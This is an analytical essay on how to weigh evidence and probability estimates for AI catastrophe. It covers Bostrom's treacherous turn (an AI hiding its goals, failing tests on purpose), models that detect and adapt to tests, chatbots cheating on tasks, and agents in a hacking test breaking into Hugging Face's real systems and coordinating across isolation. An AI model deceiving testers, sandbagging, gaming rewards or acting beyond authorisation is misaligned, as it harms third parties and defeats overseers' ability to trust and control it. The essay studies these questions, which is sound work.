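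A single day's weather can't refute a forecast of a 10% chance of rain, but people can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days with that forecast. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly contrasts P(doom), the popular name for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662. Graunt found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculations, but there are no such records behind P(doom).

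This shows that P(doom) is not a frequency. But people often reason about events that happen only once. The jury in a burglary trial compares how well the evidence fits guilt and innocence. The defendant's fingerprint on the safe is more likely if the defendant is guilty, but it doesn't rule out innocence, since the defendant may have worked in the building.

The likelihood ratio, which came up earlier in connection with alarmed experts, measures that difference:

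likelihood ratio = P(observation | danger) ÷ P(observation | no danger)

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the credence in danger, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. Falsification is the extreme case in which the ratio is 0. A scenario is therefore testable in practice if people can make an observation early enough whose ratio differs from 1.

If seeing something would raise your credence in a scenario, then looking for it and not seeing it must lower your credence, though perhaps only slightly.

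### An AI that behaves well until it can win

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues that an unfriendly AI might pass a test in which people watch it in a closed environment and release it only after many good results. A clever enough AI would see that good behaviour leads to its release, and would show its real goals only when people could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". The AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose to seem less capable, or accept being shut down because it expects the programmers to build a successor with similar goals.

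Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this reply to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some people argue against God's existence from suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer burned in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. They infer that it probably is pointless, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists answer that humans know too little to infer this, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Bostrom argues in much the same way that we can't infer that an AI is benevolent because it seems so, appealing to the gap between human minds and a far greater one.

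Critics of sceptical theism say its doubt spreads to everyday moral decisions. Someone who finds an injured child tied to a tree would have to wonder whether the child's suffering served some greater good, and so whether to help. The treacherous turn has narrower effects because it concerns only AI, but Danaher thinks they could still be drastic. If an AI can hide its intelligence, perhaps one already has. He mentions Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson as candidates.

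Danaher draws two opposite arguments from this. If such suspicions are absurd, Bostrom's idea needs revising and ordinary testing regains its value. If they are reasonable, people should be more worried than Bostrom is, stop all AI research, and hope that no system has already crossed the threshold. Danaher gives one reason to favour the second argument, which is that tests in a closed environment show only a small part of what an AI might do. He concludes that, either way, the debate needs a better standard for which possibilities deserve attention.

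The step from superintelligence to Watson is weak, because Bostrom's argument applies to an AI already capable of long-term deception, and people had no good reason to suspect a quiz-playing system of that. Danaher also compares the treacherous turn to David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. But people sometimes behave well in order to win trust, so there is a plausible reason why an AI's good behavior might not last, and there is no comparable reason to doubt that the sun will keep rising.

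Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* illustrates this with a fictional spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. The spokesperson says that everyone who invested has received 144% of their money after two years, and tells people to ignore abstract theories about the future. The record is real, but an investor would expect to see it from either an honest fund or a fraud that had not yet collapsed.

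How much a good test result should reassure people depends on how often a dangerous system would pass. Suppose that a tester starts with a 20% credence that a new system is dangerous, and that 99% of safe systems would pass the test. These invented figures give:

| Dangerous systems that would pass | Credence in danger after a pass | Credence in danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 96% |
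| 50% | 11% | 93% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 71% |
| 99% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, dangerous systems hide so well that they pass the test as often as safe ones, which is the extreme case of the treacherous turn. Good behaviour then gives no reassurance, but it isn't evidence of danger either. It would be only if dangerous systems passed *more* often than safe ones, and in that case misbehaviour would be evidence of safety. Few people who fear AI would accept this, but they can't count both results as evidence for their view.

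Repeating the test doesn't help much. In the third row, nine in ten dangerous systems can hide, and they would probably do so every time, so even a thousand passes would leave the credence only a little below 18.5%. Testers would learn more from situations that the system doesn't recognise as tests, or from studying weaker systems that are still bad at hiding.

Some of this research is under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result, which makes it less reassuring when a system passes a test. The finding shows that researchers can look for one of the abilities that a treacherous turn would require, and that they have found an early form of it. It doesn't show that the systems have dangerous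 goals, because a system could learn to recognise tests simply by being trained on many of them.

### Extinction as a theoretical problem

If experiments with powerful AI are dangerous, theory might partly replace them. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Vojtech Kovařík and two colleagues investigate what a useful theoretical model would have to contain. They start from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The hypothesis leaves open whether an AI could pursue a goal that far, so a person could accept it and still think the real risk negligible.

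The argument under examination has four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Third, humans need those surroundings to survive. Fourth, a powerful enough AI will get around restrictions on what it may do, since it could work through people, copy itself, break physical barriers, or do something its designers did not foresee.

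They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't show whether Bob is right, however accurate the model is in other ways. By the same reasoning, a model for evaluating the argument about AI needs at least these features:

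- The things people care about can't be basic parts of the model. If the AI simply chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm", the model has removed the difficulty of specifying values.
- The AI can change or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction. Crashing the boat in a racing game is not enough.
- The AI has at least one way round its restrictions, such as other agents who respond flexibly to what it does, or the ability to copy itself.

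The model should also be an honest attempt to represent reality. For a rigorous proof, experts would have to find a nearly optimal strategy for the AI and show that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some simple versions of poker, but those lack most of the other features, and nobody can do it for the real world, which has them all.

Each feature makes the mathematics harder, so a model with all of them might be too complicated to analyse. Kovařík and his colleagues conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods, because theory may be too difficult and experiments may require building the dangerous AI.

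They have not shown that a manageable model is impossible. They list what a model needs, and someone may yet find a simplification that meets all these requirements. They also suggest dividing the question into smaller problems and studying each with a simpler model. For example, a researcher could examine how often restrictions fail without also modelling the end of humanity.

If the danger is as hard to prove scientifically as claimed, the lack of proof should not reassure anyone or count in favor of those who are worried, since proof would probably be missing whether or not the danger was real.

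### The dispute over "unfalsifiable stories"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that present training methods give AIs preferences very different from human ones, and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the complaint forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replying that the book relies on parables and presents almost no evidence. They founded the AI company Mechanize, published the essay on its website, and have a commercial interest in AI development continuing.

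They ask for a theory that makes predictions about earlier systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a murderous superintelligence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict today's language models and then said their theory had been compatible with those models all along.

The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour by existing systems. For example, the chatbot Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler", and an AI model regularly cheated on programming tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that antisemitism and cheating are common human behaviours, and that most chatbots rarely behave like this.

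The six cases support the theory of alien drives only if they were more likely under that theory than under its rivals, which means a likelihood ratio above 1. In that case, Yudkowsky and Soares should have become a little less confident if chatbots had behaved perfectly. If perfect behaviour would have left them just as sure, the ratio is 1 by their own judgement, and the cases can't support their view.

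But the essay has the same problem in reverse. If cheating and blackmail count as human, and helpfulness counts as friendly, it is hard to say what would count as an alien drive. Barnett and his colleagues admit that AIs act strangely on inputs designed to trick them, but discount this because they see no reason to expect such inputs in a superintelligence's environment. That is doubtful, since people will presumably keep trying to manipulate AI systems.

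The essay compares a friendly AI to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The colleague might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's story about the Ponzi scheme, although the two seem to conflict. A poisoner would bring cookies too, so the cookies are poor evidence of good intentions. People eat them because they know hardly any colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligent machines. The two sides are therefore arguing about the starting probability of bad intentions, which present good behaviour cannot settle.

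When Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that some dangerous behaviour should not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today proves little. This is logically sound, but a theory that predicts nothing unusual before the catastrophe can't gain support until then. Another reader said that an AI's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be a threat. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter, S.K., defends the book's many metaphors, saying that they make the arguments look worse but don't make them less relevant.

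Experiments can test one part of the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which shaped humans to seek nourishing food but produced people who enjoy ice cream. Barnett and his colleagues reply that evolution could influence the brain only through genes, whereas engineers can adjust every connection in an artificial network. A reader objected that engineers have less control than this suggests, because they make those adjustments by following a fairly simple score. Researchers can compare the predictions by training systems toward a known goal and observing how the systems behave in unfamiliar situations.

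The essay also rejects the claim that people will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. It predicts a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but doesn't threaten humanity. Engineers could use that time to find and correct faults. Its length would depend on how quickly AI abilities grow.

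### Does AI speed up its own progress?

In the most extreme forecasts, a self-improving machine would far exceed human abilities within months or even days, leaving almost no time to correct anything. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the evidence for such growth is poor.

He examines a formula from Bostrom's book:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

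Let *I* stand for the AI's intelligence. If the AI does the design work itself, the effort may grow in proportion to *I*. What happens next depends on the difficulty:

| As *I* grows, further improvement becomes | Rate of improvement | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| easier, in proportion to 1/*I* | proportional to *I*² | faster than exponential, with no limit in finite time |
| neither easier nor harder | proportional to *I* | exponential |
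| harder, in proportion to *I* | constant | linear |

Bostrom's example of an intelligence explosion uses the first row. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. To justify this, he supposes that computing power doubled about every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, companies kept up the pace only by spending much more. A given amount of semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive over that period, which is evidence for rising difficulty.

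Research in other fields has also become harder. In the 1950s, every billion dollars spent on drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, and Thorstad argues that cleverer researchers can't change this because the remaining problems are themselves harder.

The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic about self-improvement. He points out that a relatively small advantage in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Early growth can also be a poor guide to later growth. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it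 to level off.

Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Designing AI also requires chips, factories and power plants, which take time to build.

Thorstad's most testable argument is that computing power grew exponentially over several decades while results in chess, weather prediction and similar tasks improved only at a steady rate. He invited supporters of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially.

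Since then, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has produced a strong candidate. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. (A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

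These figures weaken the claim that computing power brings only steady gains. They don't show that AI improvement is getting easier, because companies were also investing far more money and computing power. Unless someone measures how much effort it took, rapid progress could fit any row of the table above. The measurements are also less certain for the most capable models, where they matter most. By May 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for one new model, but warned that the test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

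AI companies publish more directly relevant figures. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier, although people still supervised the work. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models, and it has a commercial reason to present Claude as capable.

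Even if the 26% is accurate, the bottleneck argument implies only a modest speedup. If that share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the company would progress about 1.35 times as fast. At 80% it would progress 5 times as fast, and at 99% it would progress 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come when AI took over the last few tasks. OpenAI's figures suggest that this has not happened. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", but people still set the research priorities and had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours.

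People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect AI to become a very useful tool would both predict that AI will lead a growing share of research, so the likelihood ratio for that observation is probably not far above 1. If each improvement took less and less total effort, including computing power, as AI did more of the work, that would be stronger evidence for an explosion and would count heavily against Thorstad. Rising effort for each improvement would support him.

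Like Andreessen, Thorstad says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He explains that an extraordinary claim is one with a low starting probability, so the strength of evidence it needs can be calculated. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 1 in 1,000 chance needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach even odds. A ratio of 3 would raise the probability only to about 0.3%.

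Slower growth would not rule out a takeover. But Thorstad points out that people who predict one without an intelligence explosion have more to explain, including how one AI could gain power over everyone while rivals competed with it and humans had time to react.

### When systems act outside their instructions

A takeover also requires AI systems to do things that people have not authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they broke into the real computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and OpenAI both published findings on the incident in August. According to METR, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and joined the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that AIs already knowingly break rules to get rewards.

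This attack is a better test of the theory than a chatbot's offensive remark, because the agents acted against a real target without permission. In an essay eight months earlier, Mechanize's founders wrote that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. That remains true, since nobody has suggested that these agents were trying to kill anyone. But the attack shows that harmful cooperation among AI systems can happen in practice.

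How far it should change anyone's mind depends on why the agents behaved as they did. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. If so, this was a case of reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to get a high score. Researchers knew about the problem long before language models existed, and it can occur in systems that don't seek power. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

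The agents may also have failed to tell which systems they were supposed to attack. They were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what people had asked for. Whatever the agents were trying to do, they could not have done it if the engineers had isolated them properly. The attack is therefore evidence of poor containment as well as of how the agents behave.

People who fear a takeover can answer that they expect the trouble to start with reward hacking. Kovařík and his colleagues examine an argument in which a slightly wrong goal leads a system to cause damage that nobody wanted, without any hatred or love of power. Critics can accept this and still doubt that a system would go from breaking into a computer for a better score to seizing control of a country.

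Suppose that someone gave a 5% credence to an eventual AI takeover before the incident, and thinks that an incident of this kind was three times as likely if AI development is heading for a takeover as it was otherwise. The credence then rises just as it did in the example of the alarmed expert. Odds of 5 to 95 are the same as 1 to 19, and the likelihood ratio multiplies the first number:

1 : 19 → 3 : 19, which is a probability of 3 ÷ 22, or about 14%

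A critic who thinks reward hacking and poor containment made such an incident equally likely either way puts the ratio at 1 and stays at 5%. Someone who puts it at 1.5 moves to about 7%. All three can agree on every fact in the reports.

A second incident adds much less evidence than the first if both happened because of the same training method or the same weakness in containment. Multiplying the odds by 3 for each incident would raise the credence from 5% to about 32% after two, which would be too high in that case.

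Researchers could narrow the disagreement about the ratio by repeating the test in a sealed simulation and telling the agents exactly how the scoring works. If the break-ins stopped, that would support METR's explanation and bring the ratio closer to 1. If the agents still broke in and then collected passwords and computing power that could not improve their score, the critics would have to raise their ratio.

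## Estimating by past cases and by chains of premises

Likelihood ratios show how far an observation should move a credence, but somebody has to supply the starting credence. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed how researchers have arrived at such figures. They collected 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods informally on four criteria. A method is rigorous if it makes good use of the little evidence there is, and it handles uncertainty well if it shows how unsure the result is and guards against bias. It is accessible if a small research group can apply it, and useful if its results help people explain a risk or choose a policy.

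| Method | What it does | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Apply past frequencies or a simple formula | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Trace how smaller failures combine | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Do the same, but let the failures affect one another | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
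| Adapted scientific models | Extend a climate or epidemic model to extreme outcomes | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual judgement | Ask one person | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged surveys | Ask many people once | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Count some people's answers more than others' | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion | Let experts compare reasons and revise | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
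| Prediction markets | Let people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The analytical arguments need almost no evidence. The best known, the doomsday argument, starts from the idea that people alive today are unlikely to be among the first 5% of all humans who will ever live, so the number of people yet to be born is probably not enormous. Different versions give very different estimates. One gives less than a 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century.

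Simple extrapolation works for asteroids because they have hit the Earth before. For an event without precedent, Beard and colleagues describe two ways of using past data. Researchers can estimate the chance of a huge disaster from the sizes of smaller ones, as they have done with deaths from biological attacks. Or they can treat the disaster as the last in a chain of events that are easier to estimate. The engineer Martin Hellman used this second method for a nuclear war that begins with a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, multiplying the probabilities of four events leading up to the war.

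A clear method doesn't guarantee agreement. Two groups estimated the risk that research on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same chain, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Researchers had relied much more on opinion for AI, where every source in the review rested at least partly on subjective judgement. The review also criticises existential risk researchers for repeating poor estimates when better ones are available.

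### Choosing the past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases treated as similar enough to supply a starting probability. An insurer who knows only a new customer's age can start from the death rate of people that age. If the customer also smokes and runs marathons, the insurer could instead use the death rate of smokers or of runners, which are different. The reference-class problem is that one event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in those classes differ.

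In 2023, Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the arrival of an AGI with superhuman abilities. He calls the work rough and non-academic, and found starting probabilities for human extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The ends of that range come from different ways of combining and interpreting the classes, so neither belongs to a single class. But the classes clearly pull in different directions:

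| Reference class | Range of estimates over 50 years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that meet a more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The class of species that meet a more capable species raises the estimate most, and the class of known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, lowers it most. The average for the first class is more than a thousand times the average for the second. Freitas-Groff gives these two classes the most weight because he finds the others much less informative.

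The reference-class problem also arises inside a single class. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant case, the starting probability of extinction is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven seem not to have driven anything to extinction, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. Averaging over the roughly 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%. All three estimates use the same fossil evidence, and they differ because each compares a superhuman AI to a different group of newcomers.

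In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of the large animals went extinct, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that AI abilities may arrive too fast for people to adapt. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but these extinctions can't show how quickly AI will improve.

The class of threatening inventions uses a formula for events that have never happened. If *n* inventions looked as though they might end humanity and none did, the estimate for the next one is

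1 ÷ (2*n* + 2)

The risk is 1 in 22 (about 4.5%) with 10 such inventions and 1 in 182 (about 0.5%) with 90. Someone who counts each explosive and each poison gas separately will therefore get a lower risk than someone who counts "weapons" once. The record also can't include an invention that killed everyone, because no one would be left to add it. Beard and colleagues discuss this problem as "anthropic shadow".

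The record of AI systems so far shows why extrapolating from small accidents is so unreliable. Freitas-Groff fitted several standard curves to the deaths in a database of AI incidents to estimate how often an accident might kill 8 billion people. Some curves gave a yearly probability of practically zero, and one gave about 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and he says the results deserve great scepticism.

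Critics of the method call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many classes to choose from but thinks the exercise is still informative, because it shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach a given number. Of all his classes, only the large animals that humans wiped out support an extinction risk well above 10%, apart from some measures of product defects that he considers far too broad. A person who puts the risk at 60% should therefore be ready to explain why AI resembles that case, or what evidence about AI itself outweighs the comparisons.

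He also concludes that AI risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging. Most of the range of his figures for the baseline risk supports this, but the figures don't cover the marginal effect of trying to reduce that risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) was not convinced by the common argument that the fate of humans could depend on cleverer AI, as the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans. He pointed out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will control much of how they build AI.

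He therefore divided one scenario into six premises. It concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
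|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
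| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is the reported estimate of about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The 40% for premise 5 reflects arguments on both sides. If AI systems stole money or seized infrastructure, people would probably respond with recalls, laws and even bans. After several nuclear accidents, for example, countries such as the United States built fewer reactors than they might have. But people might have too little time to respond if AI abilities grew very fast. Safer systems might also cost more or work less well, which would give careless developers an advantage.

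Carlsmith gives premise 6 a high probability because he doubts that very intelligent machines would come to share good values on their own. He thinks it may turn out to be right for humans to share power with AI, but he worries that people could lose power without having chosen to.

These are one person's credences, and he asks readers to hold them "very lightly". Small changes to them can change the result a lot, because all six are multiplied. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%. So two people who differ by twenty points on each of those five can reach conclusions that differ almost sevenfold.

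A year earlier, in *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had given a higher figure: a 1 in 10 risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years. He offered it as a rough judgement. Carlsmith's estimate is easier to criticise in detail than Ord's, because a reader can accept premises 1 to 4 and dispute the fifth.

### Do chains make the risk look too small?

Breaking a story into steps can protect people from the conjunction fallacy, because it makes them notice how many things have to happen. But it can also make them underestimate the story's probability. If someone divides a woman's journey to work into twelve steps, such as finding her keys and catching the bus, and gives each a cautious 90% probability, the product is 28%, although she gets to work nearly every day.

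Here, 90% is too low for most of the steps, but people are often reluctant to say 99%. They may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Anyone judging premise 4 has to picture a world in which companies have strong reasons to use powerful AI systems and safe ones are much harder to build. If they picture today's world instead, their answer will probably be too low.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a survey that asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, and then asked them directly for the overall chance that an out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe if somebody built one. The average direct answer was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers to the six steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The estimates from the steps were therefore about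 a fifth to a quarter lower. The survey was small and its author admits that some questions were ambiguous, but the results don't suggest that dividing the estimate into six steps makes a large risk negligible.

Carlsmith answered the objection in the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He agrees that long chains can mislead, but says that refusing to break up a claim can hide how many things it requires. As a check, he wrote an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in both a negative form, in which the catastrophe happens, and a positive form, in which it does not.

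The positive form matters because *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the argument's direction as well as its length. That report covers what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could equally ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state in which a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Suppose that safety requires five things, such as a reliable way to control AI and the willingness of every leading developer to use it, and that each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones happen. The chance that all five happen is about 33%, so the risk of failing to become safe is about 67%.

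A person can't consistently assign both 5% and 67% to the same outcome, so when the two directions give such different answers, some of the steps need another look. The outcomes may also differ, since humanity could fail to reach lasting safety and still avoid disaster until 2070. The higher answer isn't necessarily right, because a list of things that must go right can become too long as easily as a list of things that must go wrong.

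Chains of premises also leave out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith's figure is the chance that all six of his premises are true, but a catastrophe could still happen if one were false. For example, premise 3 would be false if safe systems turned out to be only slightly harder to build than dangerous ones, but a careless company might still release a dangerous one. Someone might also use an obedient AI to kill people on purpose, or the disaster might come in 2080. Carlsmith says that he is examining one specific worry. His figure should therefore not be used as the total risk from AI, which must be at least as high if his estimate is right.

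Rewriting the premises doesn't solve this problem, but a fault tree can. It joins events with "and" where all of them are needed and with "or" where any one is enough. If three independent routes to disaster have probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 9.7%

Researchers have used fault trees to study AI, though they still have to supply the probabilities themselves. Bayesian networks can also represent how the routes to an outcome affect one another. When Beard and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

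### How an 18.7% answer became 1.6%

The survey of 42 people was part of an entry for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that wanted to know whether its estimates of AI risk were wrong. The entry's headline figure for the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI is 1.6%. It uses a method that Ord, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler developed for another chain of very uncertain factors, which scientists multiply to estimate how many civilisations exist in our galaxy.

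Its main claim is about uncertainty. Most people who use a chain put one best guess at each step, but they may be very unsure about each guess. An invented example with three steps shows why that matters. Suppose that each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, and that the steps are independent. There are then eight equally likely worlds:

| How many steps are at 10% | Number of worlds | Risk in each |
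|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 72.9% |
| One | 3 | 8.1% |
| Two | 3 | 0.9% |
| All three | 1 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 10% in seven of the eight worlds, because a single unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies this reasoning to many forecasts simulated from the survey answers, and concludes that we are more likely than not to live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

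That conclusion follows if the model is right, but it doesn't imply that the overall risk is lower than people had thought. The average risk across the eight worlds is 12.5%, the same as if someone had put 50% at every step and ignored the uncertainty. Accounting for the uncertainty concentrates most of the risk in one world but doesn't reduce the average.

The steps are also unlikely to be independent. If AI systems are hard to control in the laboratory, they may well be hard to correct after release, so a high probability at one step would tend to go with high probabilities at the others. In the most extreme case, all three steps have a probability of 90% or all three have a probability of 10%. The risk is then either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the average rises to 36.5%.

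### Two kinds of average

The 1.6% is so low partly because it is a geometric average. To see the effect, suppose there are only two possible worlds, which we think are equally likely. In one, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, perhaps because AI turns out to be easy to control. In the other, it is 40%.

The arithmetic mean adds the two figures and divides by two:

(0.001 + 0.4) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.20, or 20%

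The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root:

√(0.001 × 0.4) = 0.02, or 2%

If 1,000 planets each have a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and another 1,000 each have a 40% risk, then on average 1 planet of the first kind and 400 of the second will suffer one. That is 401 out of 2,000, or about 20%. An insurer that used the geometric mean, 2%, might charge each planet $2 for a policy that pays $100. It would collect $4,000 and pay out $40,100 on average. Someone who doesn't know which kind of planet we live on should therefore use the arithmetic mean to estimate the chance of catastrophe here.

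The geometric mean of probabilities has another defect here. The chances of survival in the two worlds are 99.9% and 60%, and their geometric mean is about 77%. Adding the 2% chance of catastrophe gives only 79%, when the total should be 100%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* avoids this by taking the geometric mean of odds instead. The odds of catastrophe are 1 to 999 in the first world and 2 to 3 in the second, and their geometric mean corresponds to a probability of about 2.5%. The same method gives a 97.5% chance of survival, so the two add up to 100%, but an insurer who relied on the 2.5% figure would still be ruined.

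A geometric mean does make sense for a different task, summarising several people's estimates of the same quantity. If one expert says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 20, and it would hardly change if the second expert said 1 in a million. The geometric mean is 1 in 100, ten times lower than one estimate and ten times higher than the other, and it is equally sensitive to both. There are some theoretical and practical arguments for combining forecasts this way, at least when the forecasters are about equally well informed, though researchers still disagree about it.

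The dispute over the 1.6% is therefore partly about what the survey answers represent. If they are 42 opinions about one risk, a geometric mean of odds is a defensible summary of the group's view. But the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world depends on treating the results as possible worlds, and the overall chance of catastrophe across those worlds is their arithmetic mean. For the same simulated forecasts, that mean is 9.65%, six times as high as the 1.6%.

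The essay's author replied to this criticism that no single average matters as much as the whole distribution. This is right about some decisions. In the two-world example, a government that could find out which world it was in would either relax or take drastic measures, and one can't tell from the 20% figure how useful that knowledge would be. The essay recommends more research on whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and that advice holds whichever average one prefers. The essay also doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible. Its author would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried that risk of death.

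The choice of average also affects estimates based on reference classes. For the fifty years after a superhuman AI appears, Freitas-Groff's averages range from 0.03%, the geometric mean of his classes, to 4%, the arithmetic mean. The second is more than a hundred times the first, though both summarise the same evidence. A reader who is unsure which class is right and wants a probability to bet with should use a figure closer to 4%.

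### Testable procedures or careful opinions?

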